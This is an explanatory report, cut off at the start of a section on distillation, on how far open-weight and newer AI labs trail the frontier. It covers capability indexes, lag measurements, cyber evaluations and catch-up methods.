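# Will open-weight models and new labs change the pace of frontier AI, and why is that hard to forecast?

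## What would it mean for open or new models to change the pace of the frontier?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems released by a given date. A few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them at very high cost and sell access while keeping the models private. Other developers, including the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba and a number of new companies, are some months behind, and many of them let anyone download their models. A cheap model nearly as good as the best one could reduce the profits that pay for the next advance. It could also push the leaders to move faster, or do neither.

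### Open, closed and new models

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, whereas a closed model is available only through its developer's own service or approved partners. Access varies by degrees, from models that no outsider can use to releases that include the training data and code. Most public releases stop at the weights, so the common label "open source" is usually inexact. Meta, for instance, released its Llama models under a restrictive license, with the code for running them but not the code for training them.

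Claude Fable 5.2 is a closed model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives its price as $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model without Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organizations must apply for access to it. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, is an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists a version of it hosted by Fireworks, a company that had no part in training it.

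A new entrant is a lab that begins training general-purpose models after other labs have taken the lead. Not all new entrants release their weights. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, kept the weights of its Grok 4 model private. Some established labs also release open-weight models, as OpenAI did with two in August 2025.

Followers are an economic problem for the leaders because a model costs more to make than to copy. Bengio and colleagues put the development cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the training of Grok 4 alone at around $500 million. The final training run is only part of the cost of development. According to media reports that Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarizes, OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments, and less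 for final training runs and serving customers.

Copying a trained model's weights costs almost nothing, but running the model takes chips and electricity for every answer. A company that hosts a downloaded open-weight model, where the license allows it, has only those running costs to cover, while the developer of a closed model must also earn back the cost of training and research. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody, including the developer, can recall weights once they are public.

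### Four quantities that come apart

People who say that AI is speeding up or slowing down may mean any of four things. Capability is what models can do, which researchers measure with test scores. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Investment is the money companies spend on chips, data centers, staff and experiments. The number of frontier models is how many score at or near the top. In this report, the pace of the frontier means how much the highest capability of any released model rises per year. Labs also have unreleased models, and this internal frontier may be well ahead of the public one.

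Capability, training compute and spending don't always move together, as OpenAI's 2025 releases show. GPT-4.5 came out in February and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's capability scale, explained below, compared with 138 for GPT-4.5, and took the record from an earlier OpenAI model. Yet Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

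A change in training methods explains this. Developers first pre-train a model on a large body of text, then post-train it for particular kinds of task. Until 2024, pre-training typically took a hundred times as much compute as post-training. New techniques then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could reach the same performance by spending only $20 million on pre-training and the same amount as before on post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough figure and varies by test. It also excludes the experiments needed to discover the techniques, which accounted for much of OpenAI's extra spending.

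Comparisons between labs suggest the same thing. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵, roughly an eighth as much. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher. Kimi K2.5 came out half a year after Grok 4 and roughly matched its score with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. Epoch AI marks the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, but the errors would have to be very large to change which model used more compute.

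The growth rates of computing capacity and AI capability can also diverge. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capability growth more than doubled over the same period.

The number of frontier models can rise without the frontier advancing. Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October 2026, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Customers gained another strong option, but the top score did not change because Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had already scored higher.

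### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Measuring the pace over several years is difficult because benchmarks become less informative as models improve. Once the best models score close to 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer separate them, and a model from 2023 may score close to zero on the tests that are informative in 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, into one scale. When the same models have been tested on two benchmarks, their scores show which is harder, and a chain of these overlaps connects the oldest benchmarks to the newest.

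The statistics come from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach for AI models, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula now in use:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI score, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark results, without using release date, developer or training compute. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify.

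How much a ten-point gain in ECI raises a model's benchmark score depends partly on the benchmark's slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty (145.4), but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a steeper one of 0.21. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The formula fixes only the distances between models, so Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. A score of zero has no special meaning, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80.

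A single overall score also hides differences between areas. GPT-6 Astra ranked above Claude Fable 5.1 overall, but Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found it three points behind on software engineering. Scores also shift as new results come in and methods change. Lee gave Astra an overall score of 166, but by November 11, 2026 it had risen to 169. Differences of two or three points therefore deserve little weight.

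### The current pace

Using data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of models that set a new record on release. Among models of the older type, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5, the record rose by 6 points a year. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. It went from 137 for o1-mini to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. On a benchmark like ARC-AGI, a 14-point gain can raise a score from 19% to 81%. Epoch AI also found a break in the trend on some other measures of capability, so the acceleration is probably not due to how the index is built.

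Extended to mid-November 2026, the line reaches 168, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9 and scored 174, beating the previous record of 169. The new score is six points above the line, or about five months early, and at the top edge of the interval. Bogaart and colleagues mention the possibility that AI is now speeding up AI research, but they also call the score "just one data point", which is too little to establish a new trend. A high score on the index also may not mean that a model does well on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models at the top of the index and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the six met the standard that the institute expects of an employee.

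### Three rival claims

Some people expect competitors that follow close behind the leading labs to slow the frontier. A leading lab spends heavily before it sells anything, and it needs a period of high prices to earn the money back. If a nearly equal model is available within months for little more than it costs to run, the lab has less time to charge those prices. Investors who foresee this will put less into the next generation, and the frontier will advance more slowly. This argument assumes that customers will accept a slightly worse model and that labs need profits from one model to finance the next.

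Epoch AI draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. It argues that a company can hardly keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability when others match it so soon, so the company comes under pressure to build better models. The company may also respond by improving other services, such as integration with customers' software, which would not advance the frontier. GPT-5 is an example of competitive pressure. Josh You of Epoch AI told the news site Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI then lacked the time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it used them on a smaller one. But Anthropic was another leading lab with closed models, so the episode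 is evidence that leading labs push each other to move faster, and it doesn't show whether followers add to that pressure.

The third claim is that followers make little difference because the labs with the most chips can run the most experiments and train the largest models, and so will set the pace whatever cheaper competitors do. Chips are concentrated in the United States, which has received 72% of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022, compared with about 10% for China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Kimi K2.5, which needed little compute to equal Grok 4, is a weak counterexample. By January 2026 the record had reached 155, seven points above Kimi K2.5, and matching a level that others have already passed may take much less compute than reaching it first.

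### The chain from a cheap model to a faster or slower frontier

Four things must happen for followers to slow the frontier by taking the leaders' profits, or to speed it up through competition. First, followers must get close to the leaders. Second, customers must switch to the followers, or the leaders must cut prices to keep them. Third, investors and labs must respond by spending more, less, or differently. Fourth, capability must grow at a different rate than it otherwise would have.

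Any step in this chain can fail. A small gap on an overall index, which Epoch AI put at an average of four months between January and May 2026, may not mean a small gap on the work that a given customer wants done. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did, but competition from followers is only one possible cause. Leaders also become more efficient, and Anthropic charged less for Fable 5.2 than for the previous version even though the new model set a record. Lower prices can also attract so many new users that revenue rises.

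Whether open or new models speed up or slow down the frontier depends on how investors and labs respond. With the same thin lead, one lab may cut its budget and another may borrow to extend it. Even when spending changes, capability may not change in proportion, as happened between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Followers could also advance the frontier by overtaking the leaders or by publishing a method that the leaders adopt, neither of which depends on prices or investors.

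Past scores are of limited help in telling these effects apart. Their timing rules out some explanations. For example, the faster trend began in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1, the open-weight reasoning model that drew the most attention to followers, so R1 cannot have started it. A modest effect would be much harder to detect. If followers made the frontier rise 10% faster or slower, the difference after one year would be 1.4 points, while the forecast's 90% interval is almost ten points wide. That difference would take more than four years to reach six points, the amount by which Fable 5.2 alone exceeded the trend.

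## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models?

Most researchers who measured the lag in 2026 put the best open-weight models between two and ten months behind the best closed ones. Much of that spread comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026, was about two months behind on some tests and about eight on others.

### Computing a lag

A measurement from December 3, 2026, shows how the calculation works. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, because it puts old and new models on a common scale. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Raschka then looked for the first day on which the public could use a closed model that scored 337 or more. That was September 1, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot published Kimi's weights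 on November 4, so the lag at release was 64 days. In general:

lag = D − T

D is the date of the measurement, and T is the date when a closed model first scored at least as high as the open-weight one.

The choice of D matters. Customers could pay Moonshot for access to K3.1 Pro from October 23, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and counting to that day gives 52 days. By December 3 no better open-weight model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) took this to mean that Moonshot needed 93 days to match the American model, but it needed 64 at most. (December 3 was also the day on which the lag should have reached zero, according to a straight-line projection by Dborin, in *Prediction*.)

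The lag of open-weight models behind the frontier grows by a day every day until a stronger open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. Lags measured on release days are therefore shorter than the average over all days. If a stronger open-weight model came out every two months, the average lag would be about a month longer than the lag on release days.

On December 3, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind the best Chinese one. Ergo scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

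The measured lag depends on when companies happen to release models, so *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives a range. Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on July 16, 2026. From early benchmark results, scaling01 calculated a provisional ECI score of 155.5, between the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex from February 5 and GPT-5.4 Pro from March 5. The lag is 5.3 months counting from the weaker model and 4.4 months counting from the stronger one. Raschka's rule is always to count from the stronger model, which gives the low end of such a range. Trend lines fitted to the best American and Chinese models reduce the effect of release timing and give a lag of 6.1 months.

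### How long until a follower reaches today's best?

All these lags are backward-looking. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368, 31 points above K3.1 Pro, but we can't use the 93-day lag to predict when an open-weight model will reach 368. That wait is the forward-looking lag, and nobody can measure it until an open-weight model reaches that score. The two lags would be equal if leaders and followers improved at the same steady rate, but the forward-looking lag is longer after a leader makes an unusually large jump.

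Claude Mythos Preview was such a jump. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, and gave access only to selected organizations. scaling01 put its ECI score at about 161 and extended the trend of the best Chinese models to estimate when they would reach that score. The central estimate was March 7, 2027, with a 90% band from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. That implies a lag of perhaps 11 months from the announcement of Mythos Preview, whereas the best Chinese model in July 2026 had matched the frontier of about five months earlier.

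K3.1 Pro may already have beaten that forecast. It matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, and Fable 5.1 has an ECI score of about 166. If K3.1 Pro did equally well on the ECI, an open-weight model passed 161 less than seven months after Mythos Preview, before the start of the forecast band. But Kimi K3 was much closer to the frontier on another Artificial Analysis index than on the ECI, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, could also be further behind on the ECI than on the Progress Index.

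### Results on general indexes

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months and about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since January 2023. For January 1 to May 28, 2026, it found an average gap of four months and 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points.

For each day of the 2026 period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is lenient because a model that is probably worse can still pass. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's estimated score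 to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

The stricter figure fits the 8-point gap better. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to gain 8 points and gains fewer than 5 in four months.

The change from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap has widened. The first average covers almost three years and the second only five months. Epoch AI also revises scores as results come in. For example, GPT-5's lead over OpenAI's earlier o3 model was about 6 points in the October 2025 data but less than 3 points in the May 2026 data.

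Lags are usually shorter on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's main index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied one version of it to 324 open-weight models and found 23 that had set an open-weight record. As of June 17, 2026, the latest model to do so was GLM-5.2 from the Chinese lab Z.ai, 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. Recent record-setters were about 2 to 3.5 months behind at release, compared with a peak of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. The peak is less reliable than the recent figures because this version of the index uses tests so hard that early models all score near the bottom, where their order is noisy.

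Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of index can matter. scaling01 found it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the frontier on the Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 was good at both. It was much weaker on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, where it trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. scaling01 thinks the Intelligence Index measures everyday usefulness and the ECI is a better measure of general capability. On that view, the shorter lag matters more to a company choosing a coding model, and the longer one is more relevant to how far the frontier has moved ahead.

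Even for everyday usefulness, a model's rank can change when researchers measure it on real work. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, as Willison noted. On Agent Arena it ranked first among open-weight models but 13th overall, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site ITHome. Agent Arena's ranking is based on real sessions, including more than 17,500 for K3.1 Pro. It tracks whether users confirmed that the task was done, complained or corrected the model, and whether the model's commands failed. One company can have several models on the list, so 13th place doesn't show how many months K3.1 Pro is behind the frontier.

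### Cyber skills

Governments follow the lag most closely in hacking, because defenders can use it to estimate how long they have before anyone can download a given capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

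The two ends of the newer range come from different tests of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. AISI gave it 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of compiled code does. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. AISI also had it attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

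AISI warned that its July result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Later results suggest that followers have kept up fairly well:

- In September, Anthropic reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete working exploits by itself. Anthropic had called Mythos Preview the first model able to do this. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, work for a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber skills.
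- In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 at the level of the closed frontier 6 to 7 months earlier. The figure comes from a version of the ECI for cyber skills, which Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports.
- In December, AISI found that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, on three new simulated networks. Moonshot had published the weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

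A model's overall score is a poor guide to its cyber skills. A week after Kimi K3 came close to the frontier on the Intelligence Index, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall on their joint cyber test, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

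Some of the lag in cyber capabilities may also be deliberate. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing its weights. In such cases, the lab could have built a more capable model than the lag suggests.

Open-weight models can lag by a similar amount on skills unlike hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning, in which models answer questions about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

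### Public and private benchmarks

Developers can train on the questions in a public benchmark, either on purpose or by failing to remove them from the training data. Private benchmarks are harder to train for because the testers keep the questions secret.

CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro put the model further behind the frontier than DeepSeek's own report did. On the benchmarks in that report, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks from five fields, two of them not public, and committed to the set before it saw the results. It combined the scores using a simpler form of the method behind the ECI, and found V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

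On five science and mathematics benchmarks, V4 Pro was either ahead of Opus 4.6 or one percentage point behind. But it scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on PortBench, a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, and 46% to 63% on the non-public part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Private test questions do not fully explain these gaps, because V4 Pro also trailed, 32% to 46%, on hacking challenges that CAISI took from an existing training platform.

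Other testers' results for the same model fall between the two extremes.

| Tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Lag at release | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report | about 2 months | CAISI |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months | yaroslavvb |
| Short cyber tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| Simulated network attack | more than 7 months | AISI |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | about 8 months | CAISI |

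The pattern extends beyond one model. A 2026 comparison used 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, and measured how many months after the first closed model the first open-weight model reached each of a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart. Open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. Closed labs can train for public tests too, so the difference suggests that open-weight developers do more of it. Epoch AI considers this explanation plausible and warns that its own four-month figure may therefore be too low.

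Private tests can also be unfair to open-weight models. To keep their questions secret, testers often run these models through a hosting company other than the developer, and a faulty setup there can lower scores without anyone noticing. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a given score early by luck. And some private tests are not fully private. OpenAI, for example, has had access to FrontierMath problems, which could have raised the scores of closed models.

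For V4 Pro at least, most of the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates seems to come from which tests were used. Poor hosting probably does not explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran the model on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions.

### Does the gap close faster each time?

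In a SemiAnalysis article, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the lag grows and shrinks in cycles. SemiAnalysis is a firm that studies the chip and AI industries. In their account, a leading lab jumps ahead by finding a new way to make models useful, then others work out what it did and catch up. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, when labs mostly made models larger; reasoning, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview; and agentic, in which models carry out long tasks with software tools.

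For each era, Cloutier and colleagues chose about four benchmarks that people cared about at the time. They scaled the scores so that the best result was 100, then averaged them with equal weights. At the start of the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B scored 39.9, a gap of 35.8 points. The second era began with a gap of only 12.1 points between o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era, and found that the time roughly halved twice.

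| Era | First closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken | Average time between frontier releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months | 213 days |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | 120 days |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days |

(The 17 months count from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers.)

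Three eras give only two halvings, and the pattern disappears with small changes in how the lags are measured. On the Progress Index, the original DeepSeek-R1 had already matched o1-preview in January 2025, a lag that Raschka puts at 130 days, or 4.3 months. With that figure, the lags are 17, 4.3 and 4.8 months, so open-weight models caught up no faster in the third era than in the second.

The measured lag also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the agentic benchmarks, but Cloutier and colleagues start the era with Opus 4.5 because experts found it more reliable in use. They report that open-weight models took 6 months to pass GPT-5.2, which is well over half the 8.5 months for o1-preview. In the first era, DeepSeek V3 nearly equaled GPT-4o in December 2024, with 94.1 points to 95.5, about seven and a half months after GPT-4o came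 out in May. That lag is shorter than the one for o1-preview in the next era.

The benchmarks for the third era also don't settle which model is better. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on them, but Cloutier and colleagues say they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to how easily developers can train for public benchmarks.

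The faster closing times also look less impressive because leading labs sped up their releases too. They released a new model every 213 days on average in the first era and every 51 days in the third. Measured in frontier releases, the time open-weight models took to match an era's first model was about 2.4 in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third. By the time Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5, the frontier was nearly three releases further ahead.

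Other evidence on the trend is mixed. AISI found that open-weight models' lag in cyber capabilities shrank between 2025 and July 2026. But in the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests.

The claim that the gap reopens is better supported than the claim that it halves. Part of the reopening comes from the method, since each era starts with a new set of benchmarks on which the newest closed models stand out. But AISI also saw exceptionally large jumps from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in cyber tests that it was already using. The newsletter Interconnects makes a similar argument in commercial terms, that the best closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks" while open-weight models make older tasks cheap.

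### Models that labs have not released

Every lag in this section is counted from the date a closed model reaches users outside the lab, but the lab's own staff have the model earlier. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the announcement. The first model of similar strength that anyone could buy was Fable 5, which became available on June 9.

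When Amazon released Ergo's weights on December 1, the model was 175 days behind Fable 5, counting from Anthropic's announcement. Counting from the February 24 version of Fable 5, the lag would be 280 days. This is only a rough illustration, because the February version may have been weaker than the announced one. Followers also finish their models before publishing them, so the error in the measured lag is the difference between the leader's delay and the follower's.

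Safety testing and limits on release may lengthen the delay between training and release at the leading labs. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 seemed so close to the frontier in July 2026 partly because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back stronger models. Fable 5.1 did come out less than seven weeks later.

Long delays between training and release are not new. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training. If Mythos finished training in mid-February, the delay before Fable 5 was 114 days. Judging by these two cases, leading labs have not become slower to release models, so growing delays would not explain why open-weight models seem to catch up faster.

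The lag between publicly released models is the relevant one for prices and revenue, since customers can buy only what is on sale. The lag in what labs can build is probably longer, but outsiders can't measure how much longer.

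## How do labs with less compute catch up, and can they overtake?

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Yet Z.ai's models were only months behind the frontier in 2026. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho examines three ways a lab with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

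A gain that both sides share does not narrow the gap. If a technique makes the leader's compute L times as productive and the follower's F times as productive, then:

remaining gap = compute gap × L / F

If a lab is ten times behind the leader, a technique that doubles everyone's productivity still leaves it ten times behind. It catches up only if the technique multiplies its productivity by ten times as much as the leader's.

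A model trained with much less compute can be only a little less capable. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and it scored 145 on the ECI. GPT-5 had scored 150 three months earlier with about 16 times as much compute, though its compute estimate is speculative. Nathan Lambert writes the newsletter Interconnects and used to build open models at Ai2, an American research institute. His *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) suggests that performance may rise with the logarithm of compute, in which case each tenfold increase would add about the same number of points.

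### Inventing better methods

In Ho's view, followers can overtake the leaders only by inventing better methods, because copying and training on the leaders' outputs mainly help them catch up. A shortage of compute may even encourage invention, because a lab with few chips has to look for ways to save compute. It also loses less when an unproven design fails than a lab whose training runs are many times larger.

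Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a recent example of such savings. It has 896 specialized sub-networks, called experts, and activates only 16 at a time. Moonshot also changed how information passes along a text and between the model's layers, and improved its training data. According to the launch announcement, which Interconnects quotes, these changes together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into capability. But the figure compares Moonshot with its own earlier work, and the leaders were improving too. To make up a tenfold gap, Moonshot would need two or three gains of that size that the leaders did not match.

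Ho thinks the leading labs are more likely to find new methods first. Researchers need compute to check whether an idea still works in a large model, and AI labs use most of their compute for experiments. Some inventions also help the leaders most because they save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. The Transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, is one example. The leaders can also pay researchers more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 for junior researchers at DeepSeek.

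Labs with more compute also have a stronger record of major discoveries. Google and OpenAI developed Transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that predict how performance grows with compute, and reasoning models. Ho concedes, however, that these discoveries may not have needed much compute.

Two open-weight models from the summer of 2025 allow a rough comparison at about equal training compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B used about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, in its July version, scored 145 on the ECI. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 140. This is only weak evidence that Alibaba trained more efficiently, because the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly and OpenAI may not have put its best methods into a model it was giving away. Any advantage could also have come from distilling other models rather than inventing better methods.

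Lambert became more optimistic about the followers during 2026. In February he called it misleading to say that Chinese labs were substantially more efficient. He thought open models could take the lead only through a fundamental change, such as a hundredfold cut in training costs. In July, after K3, he described Chinese labs as "far more capital efficient" and thought most people should raise their estimate of China's chance of taking the lead. But he attributed much of that efficiency to catching up, which costs less than inventing the next approach. If so, the advantage would shrink as a follower neared the frontier and had fewer proven methods left to copy.

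### Copying the leaders' methods

A lab that knows what worked elsewhere can skip many failed experiments. Methods spread when researchers talk to each other, change jobs or reconstruct a rival's work from public information. Knowing that something is possible also helps, because other labs can then commit people and compute to it.

Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team that knew only the outline of the design had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and probably used about half the compute.

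Reasoning models spread in a similar way. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and, more speculatively, 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and that post-training added little compute. If both estimates are right, DeepSeek matched OpenAI's method with a tenth of the training compute. The estimates exclude experiments before the final runs, and Ho considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated.

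DeepSeek did not overtake OpenAI with R1, however. OpenAI had announced its next reasoning model, o3, a month before R1 came out. When o3 was released in April 2025, it scored 147 on the ECI, compared with 139 for R1. Part of R1's efficiency came from general progress that helped every lab. GPT-4 had used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute in 2023, five times as much as R1, and scored 126.

Leaders also copy each other, perhaps faster than followers can copy them. Ho had heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

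Even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not let them skip most of the experimentation. Economists who study how research at one firm benefits others find sizable effects, but nothing close to tenfold. In one estimate, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%.

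Followers can also learn from each other. Lambert points out that Chinese labs build openly on their rivals' published work, while people in Silicon Valley share technical secrets with friends after work. If ten labs, each with a tenth of a leader's compute, shared all their results and never repeated an experiment, they could together learn roughly as much as the leader. But much of what they share is public, so the leaders can read it too.

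### How distillation works

In distillation, a lab trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and in the original technique the student learns to match all of these probabilities. If the teacher gives "Paris" a probability of 90% and "Lyon" 4%, the student learns to match both numbers, which carry more information than the word "Paris" alone.

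Companies that sell access to closed models do not reveal all these probabilities. An outside lab can collect only the text that the teacher writes, and most people now call training on that text distillation as well. The process has several steps:

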